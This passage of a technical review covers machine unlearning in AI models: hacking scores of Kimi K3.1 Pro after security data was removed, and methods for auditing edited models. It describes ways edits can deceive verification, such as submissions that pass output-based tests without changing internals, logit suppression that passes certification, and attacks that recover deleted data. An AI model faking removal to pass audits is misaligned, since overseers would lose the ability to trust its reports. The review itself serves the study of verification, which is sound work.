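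Independent results confirm that the released model is much better at hacking than its predecessor. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports tests by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates models. K3.1 Pro scored 95% on the company's version of CyberGym, up from 58% for K3, and 64% on its Cyber Index, up from 41%. These tests didn't include the version trained on the security data, so they don't measure the effect of removing it. They also rank the models differently, with K3.1 Pro ahead of a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 57% on the Cyber Index.

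Much of the remaining ability may come from K3. K3.1 Pro starts from K3's weights, so the removal couldn't affect what K3 had already learned. In a joint US–UK evaluation described by NIST, the US standards agency, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. The rest may come from general coding practice, since finding a flaw requires much the same understanding of a program as repairing it. Moonshot's figures can't show how much each source contributes. *Deep Ignorance* pretrained models without material on biological threats. Doing the same with security material would help to answer this, but hacking can't be separated from programming as cleanly as specific biological facts can from general biology.

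The figures can't show removal without a relearning test, because the 9.5 points describe the model before anyone retrains it. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can add security data back. OpenAI tested for this before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes training the model on hacking challenges to make it as dangerous as possible. The retrained model still performed worse than o3, an OpenAI model whose weights were not public.

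Moonshot justifies releasing K3.1 Pro by comparing it with other models, not by claiming that it can't hack. According to Maier, the company aims not to release open weights that are better at hacking than every existing model, and it rates K3.1 Pro below closed models that had been public for at least three months. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, in which the developer Thinking Machines explains its own release decisions, treats such a finding as important but not sufficient. Closed models run behind filters that their developers can tighten after an attack, so a less capable open model can still give attackers more help.

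## Audits of edited models

An audit of an edited model has to establish what the developer changed, whether the target information is still in the model, and whether someone outside the company can verify the developer's claims. Evidence on one of these points often doesn't help with the others. For example, anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and test how well it hacks, but the score doesn't show what Moonshot changed or whether the missing skill would return.

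### A record of the edit

Small edits are easy to record exactly. If activations have 4,096 entries, a steering vector has 4,096 numbers, and a half-space filter needs one more for its threshold. A rank-one edit to a square weight matrix of that width can change 16.8 million weights, but two vectors with 8,192 numbers in total describe it completely. An auditor with the matrix from before and after the edit can check the record, up to rounding error, by subtracting one from the other. With some sample text, the auditor can also compute predictors of recovery such as FRAG.

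*TrustErase* (2026) audits unlearning with separate structural and functional checks. A verification authority trains the model and issues a secret "passport", a small matrix C, for each unlearning task. The provider then serves a model with weights W₀ + BĈA, where W₀ holds the base weights, A and B are the outer factors of a low-rank edit, and Ĉ is the passport the provider actually used. The structural check compares Ĉ with C. The functional check compares the served model's behaviour with that of a model built with C.

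Passing both checks shows that the provider applied the agreed edit, but not that the edit removed anything, because the comparison model contains the same edit. Similarly, two vectors describe a ROME edit exactly, but the edited model may still produce the old fact when a prompt states it in reverse.

### Restoring features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that encodes an activation as a long list of features, only a few of them active at once, and then reconstructs the activation from that list. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to test whether edited image classifiers still represented a class of images that they no longer predicted.

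In one audit, researchers fine-tuned ViT-B/16, a pretrained image model, on two ten-class datasets. They applied 12 unlearning methods to one class from each dataset, birds in CIFAR-10 and petrol pumps in ImageNette. For each class, they chose the 20 or 40 features that best identified it. Switching these features off in the original model cut accuracy on that class by 83 to 99 percentage points and changed accuracy on the other classes by at most about half a point.

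The test puts the features back into the unlearned model. If a feature's value is u in the unlearned model and o in the original, its restored value is

u + α(o − u), with α = 10.

The rebuilt activation then passes through the unlearned model's remaining layers. If the model recognises the class again, Jang and colleagues conclude that unlearning had only suppressed it. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class for six of the methods, before restoration and after it at the best of the three layers tested.

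| Method | Birds | Petrol pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the other classes | 0 → 99.6% | 0 → 99.0% |
| Random labels | 0 → 100% | 0 → 99.8% |
| SCRUB | 6.0 → 100% | 0 → 95.9% |
| SALUN | 0 → 96.3% | 0 → 100% |
| SSD, which shrinks selected weights | 1.3 → 48.3% | 0 → 38.6% |
| EU-K, which resets the last layers | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |

Seven of the 11 methods other than retraining returned to more than 80% on both datasets. By this test, most of the approximate methods had only suppressed the class.

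Retraining also failed the test. Jang and colleagues attribute this to features the model learned in pretraining, before it saw either dataset. The experiment therefore has no control that never learned about birds. Some unlearning methods did better than retraining. When the researchers restored features at layer 9, accuracy on petrol pumps reached 84.8% in the retrained model and only 0.5% after SCRUB.

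The restored values also come from the original model. With α = 1, the formula gives exactly o, whatever the unlearned model computed. With α = 10, it overshoots; for example, u = 0.5 and o = 2 give 15.5. The test thus shows that the later layers can still use the features, not that the unlearned model still produces them. EU-K's perfect result is likewise ambiguous, since its reset layers may be unable to use features that the earlier layers still compute. Jang and colleagues also caution that sparse autoencoders can find features even in untrained networks. Their experiments cover only image classifiers and the forgetting of whole classes.

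### Measuring depth by activation patching

Activation patching copies activations from one model run into another and then lets the computation continue. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) uses it to test whether an edited language model's activations still carry the information that unlearning was meant to remove. The test copies those activations into the original model, which can still produce the answer and can use any trace of it. If the original model then fails to give the answer, the copied activations no longer carry the information.

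The Unlearning Depth Score compares the edited model with a retrained reference, layer by layer, for each forgotten answer. At each layer, r is the fall in the answer's average log-probability when activations from the reference are copied in, and e is the fall when the edited model's activations are copied in instead. Layers where r is 0.05 or less don't count. At the others, the erased share is e/r, limited to the range from 0 to 1. The score is the average of these shares, weighted by r.

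Suppose two layers have r = 0.5 and 1.5, and e = 0.1 and 0.9. The erased shares are 0.2 and 0.6, and the score is (0.5 × 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.6)/2 = 0.5. A score of 0 means the information is intact, and a score of 1 means the edited model's activations reveal no more of it than the reference's.

The main tests used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and TOFU. Models that had never seen 10% or 50% of the forget set scored 0.15 and 0.50, so the score closely tracked the share of the set they hadn't seen. It also separated 30 models that had learned the forget set from 30 that hadn't, with an AUROC of 0.971, the best of 20 measures. Centred kernel alignment and Fisher information, which Xu and colleagues used to study relearning, reached only 0.648 and 0.712. A threshold score of 0.77 best separated the two groups of models.

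Lee and colleagues then scored 150 models edited with eight methods. For each method, they picked the best version based on forgetting, privacy and general ability, without using the new score. Only two methods exceeded 0.77. UNDIAL, which trains a model on adjusted versions of its own output probabilities, scored 0.871, and AltPO, which teaches plausible alternative answers, scored 0.816. RMU scored 0.667 and NPO 0.619. Training the model to answer "I don't know" scored 0.251. One model trained this way scored 0.624 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on names, book titles and other facts.

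Patching can find information that the logit lens misses. The logit lens applies a model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer. For the forgotten answer "historical fiction", it gave an erasure score of 0.801, while patching gave 0.209. Lee and colleagues attribute this gap to the edit shifting the activations so that the fixed output step could no longer decode them, although the original model's later layers still could. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, an earlier paper by Hong, Yu and colleagues, similarly projects weights onto the vocabulary to look for traces of a concept.

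The score needs a retrained model as a reference. Without one, the second set of measurements alone still ranks models in almost the same order as the score (rank correlation 0.994), but no fixed value indicates successful removal. Capping the score at 1 also hides excessive suppression. Models learn TOFU's facts through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger's results suggest that this makes the facts easier to remove.

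Lee and colleagues suggest that developers could use the score instead of repeating their evaluations after quantization and relearning, because it is stable under both. This claim is too strong for relearning, since Rosati and colleagues changed how fast models relearn without changing the information in them.

### Checking a provider's claim

Both internal tests need access to activations, but a customer usually sees only outputs, which the provider controls. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) produced responses that passed output-based tests of unlearning about 97% of the time, although the models' internal representations hadn't changed.

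Their own verifier runs the original and edited models in a controlled environment and compares their activations. It checks whether activations changed more on the forgotten examples than on similar retained ones, so that general drift doesn't count as forgetting. Its verdicts were correct 98.9% of the time for whole classes and 94.9% for individual examples, and it rejected more than 99% of the deceptive submissions. The main experiments used image classifiers. A positive verdict means that the edit changed how the model represents the forgotten examples, but an edit could do that without removing the information.

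An auditor can also test the unlearning algorithm instead of a single model. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, start from a formal standard called certified unlearning. The simplest form of this standard allows the probability of any outcome to differ between unlearning and retraining by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.11.

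The auditor trains a model on data that includes a random half of some candidate batches, runs the algorithm to unlearn that half, and guesses from the resulting model which batches were unlearned. If the guesses beat chance by enough over many runs, they imply a minimum value for ε. This minimum was very small for two algorithms with proven guarantees. It often exceeded 50 to 60 for methods without them, including gradient ascent and fine-tuning on the retain set. An ε of 50 allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, which provides no protection.

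This audit can refute a claim but not confirm it, because a better guesser might succeed where this one failed. It also requires many training runs, which would be far too expensive with a large language model.

### An audit score the provider can compute

A company that receives a deletion request might want to give the user some evidence that it complied. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose a score for this purpose. For an answer to a given prompt, it is

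G = average over the answer's tokens of (log p₀ − log pᵤ),

where p₀ and pᵤ are the probabilities that the original and edited models give to each token. If the original gives every token of a forgotten answer a probability of 0.5 and the edited model gives it 0.05, then G = log 10 = 2.3. For a retained answer whose token probabilities slip from 0.5 to 0.45, G is only 0.1.

Tiwary and colleagues call a method auditable if this score separates the forget set from the retain set, as measured by AUROC. They computed four versions of the score, three of them based on other differences between the models' output distributions. For each method they used the best version, which favours high AUROC values.

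One study tested 11 unlearning methods on TOFU for auditability, forgetting, performance on retained facts, and resistance to leakage. Leakage means that someone who sees only the answers can tell which questions concern deleted data. No method met all four criteria. NPO, UNDIAL and Entesari and colleagues' primal-dual method fell short only in performance on retained facts, while DPO fell short only in resistance to leakage. Three methods failed on auditability.

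These verdicts depend on the model. SatImp, which reweights the forgetting loss, failed three of the four criteria in the overall comparison and partly met the other. But on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored 1.000 for auditability and 0.991 for retained facts.

### GapWiden and GapVeil

Tiwary and colleagues create a missing audit signal through further training, which they call GapWiden. The loss on the forget set is max(0, 6 − G), so training pushes the gap G for each forgotten answer up to 6. A second term keeps the gap near zero on retained answers. At G = 6, a typical token of a forgotten answer is about 400 times less likely than in the original model. After gradient ascent, the 8-billion-parameter model had an auditability of 0.623, and GapWiden raised this to 1.000.

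A high score is weak evidence of deletion when the developer has trained the model to produce it. Suppose the original model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, and the developer subtracts 10 from that token's logit, the value the model converts to a probability. The probability falls to about 0.0004 and G rises to 7.7, well above the target, even though the weights have not changed.

A target of 6 may also go beyond what real deletion would produce. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* reports that TOFU's retrained reference model has an average loss of only about 0.5 to 2 on the forgotten answers. G can't exceed that loss, so the retrained model would score at most about 2. These losses come from Phi-1.5, a different model, but they suggest that GapWiden trains models to avoid the answer more strongly than a model that had never learned it would.

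A wide gap also makes the edit easier for outsiders to notice. With one method, CEU, GapWiden raised an attacker's advantage in recognising questions about deleted data from 0.11 to 0.26, where 0 is chance and 0.5 is certainty.

The second stage, GapVeil, hides the gap by answering users with the original model. It uses the edited model to compute G for each draft answer. If G is below a threshold, the user receives the draft. Otherwise, GapVeil bans the draft's content words and tries again, up to three times. If every draft fails, it returns the one with the lowest G. This resembles rejection sampling from the closest safe distribution, but the word bans distort that distribution and the limit on attempts lets some failing drafts through.

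The table gives averages over the 11 methods, before and after the full procedure. The TOFU results are for the 8-billion-parameter model. MUSE is a benchmark built on news articles and books. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Test | Forgetting | Retained knowledge | Leakage resistance | Auditability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 10% of authors | 0.904 → 0.927 | 0.631 → 0.955 | 0.753 → 0.993 | 0.944 → 0.997 |
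| MUSE news | 0.575 → 0.887 | 0.569 → 0.380 | 0.769 → 0.833 | 0.846 → 0.993 |
| MUSE books | 0.760 → 0.917 | 0.420 → 0.400 | 0.843 → 0.902 | 0.812 → 0.994 |

On MUSE, the forgotten and retained texts share many names and phrases, so the filter also blocked correct answers about retained material. The leakage scores overstate privacy because an attack that does worse than chance counts as perfect privacy, even though the attacker could reverse every guess. When Tiwary and colleagues allowed for reversed guesses, the attacker still had an advantage of 0.11 to 0.15 with every method.

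The most serious objection is that the audit score describes the edited model, while users receive text from the original, which still holds everything it learned from the deleted data. The edited model serves only as a detector, so the complete system is an output filter and can only suppress the information. Tiwary and colleagues warn that someone with access to either model's weights might use the difference between the models to extract the deleted data, and that releasing such weights would carry severe privacy risks.

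The provider also computes the score, so a user has to trust the provider or an auditor with access to both models. Even an accurate score would show only that the two models differ on the requested data.

### Traces in a model's outputs

Outsiders can sometimes detect unlearning without the provider's help. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise edited models from their text or the activations just before the output. They tested models edited with RMU and NPO, using questions from WMDP and MMLU. Detection accuracy exceeded 90% even on prompts unrelated to the forgotten material, and larger models were easier to detect. They also found that activations gave a clearer signal than text, that a detector trained on one model often worked on others, and that output statistics could reveal whether a question belonged to the forget set.

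A trace of this kind is evidence that someone edited the model and that the unlearning was imperfect. A retrained reference model was never edited this way, so an unlearned model that matched it exactly would have no trace to detect.

A trace of unlearning can also reveal what a user wanted to hide, since a deletion request implies that the data was there. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, point out that an attacker may be able to infer the targets of unlearning even without recovering the knowledge itself. GapVeil's leakage test relied on a few fixed signs, such as refusals and repetition, so a trained classifier like Chen and colleagues' might find more.

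### Leaks from comparing two versions

Comparing a model before and after a deletion is the obvious way to verify the deletion, but it can expose other people's data. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, tested this on image classifiers retrained without 5% of their training data. Retraining barely changed the models' confidence on images that stayed in the training data, but changed it more on images the models had never seen. By comparing the two versions, the researchers could tell with 82% to 94% accuracy whether an image was in the retained data. With only one version, the same procedure was 69% to 86% accurate, where guessing would be 50% accurate.

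Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of each example, reduced the attack to near chance. It also lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 33 to 43 points.

Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, show that perfect retraining can itself leak data. Suppose a service publishes the median of 3, 5 and 9, which is 5, and the person who contributed 9 then asks for deletion. If the service takes the lower middle value when the count is even, the new median is 3, which reveals another person's number.

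They also prove that an algorithm can solve a specially constructed task with strong privacy as long as nobody deletes anything. Once deletions begin, an attacker who controls a few records can delete them one by one and reconstruct almost the whole dataset from the retrained results. Their alternative definition of safe deletion requires that an attacker learn nothing about the remaining data beyond what the first result and the deleted values reveal.

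*Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes an attack on language models that extracts deleted data even after exact retraining, if the attacker has output scores from both the original and retrained models. This is a strong reason to give the two models to a trusted auditor rather than to the public. If the original weights are already public, the developer no longer has that choice.

### Certification without a retrained reference

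An auditor with full access still has to decide how much forgetting is enough, usually without a retrained reference model. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* tested whether an auditor can decide this without a reference by building references for small models and checking whether those references would pass the proposed tests.

The researchers taught nine models, with 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters, four invented facts to forget and four to retain. With five random seeds each, this gave 45 cases and 820 unlearned candidates. The first certificate had three requirements:

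- The model must show no sign of remembering the forgotten facts in new wordings.
- Its loss on retained facts must be at most 0.5.
- After relearning the forgotten facts, it must end within a KL divergence of 0.5 from the original model.

The retrained reference met all three thresholds in only one of the 45 cases. The thresholds were badly set, since even the original model, which had learned the retained facts, failed to meet the retain-loss limit in 41 cases.

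The memory test worked much better alone. It compares the forgotten facts with similar invented facts that the model was never trained on, and rejects the model if the forgotten ones are significantly easier for it. In a separate check with new wordings, it rejected the original model in all 45 cases and accepted the reference in 44. New wordings are essential because candidates that looked adequate when compared with the reference on familiar wordings still retained the facts when the wording changed.

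The test also needs enough comparison facts. With four forgotten facts and four comparison facts, there are 70 ways to divide the ranks between the two groups, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. Testing 20 candidates at an overall 5% level requires a p-value of 0.0025 or less for each, so the test could never reject a model, however much it retained. With 16 comparison facts, the smallest possible p-value falls to about 0.0002.

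The researchers then reset the thresholds to match the reference's results and the variation between retraining runs. The new certificate accepted 38 of the 820 candidates, in 15 of the 45 cases. Of the accepted candidates, 29 came from the Qwen models, whose retraining runs varied most. When every model family had to meet the strictest tolerance, only four candidates passed.

Deliberate suppression could still defeat the tests. The researchers left the knowledge intact but subtracted 10 from the scores of tokens in the answers to be forgotten. In 12 of the 45 cases, this happened to put the answers close to the reference's level, and the model passed every test that relied only on running it. The suppressed model would relearn the facts almost at once, so a relearning test or an inspection of the weights could reveal the suppression.

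For some facts, an auditor of this kind can't tell what level of forgetting is right. The paper proves, under assumptions about how the candidates differ, that an auditor without the reference can choose a good candidate only if the other measurements determine how well the reference would do on the forgotten facts. Suppose two situations produce identical measurements, but the reference can guess the fact in only one of them. Any fixed procedure makes the same choice in both, so it must be wrong in at least one.

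A model can partly predict TOFU's answers from their style. The reference model's loss on the forgotten answers was at most about 2, compared with about 8 on questions about material it had never seen. When the procedure used those unseen questions as the baseline, all 16 candidates appeared to retain too much in every run, so it certified none of them.
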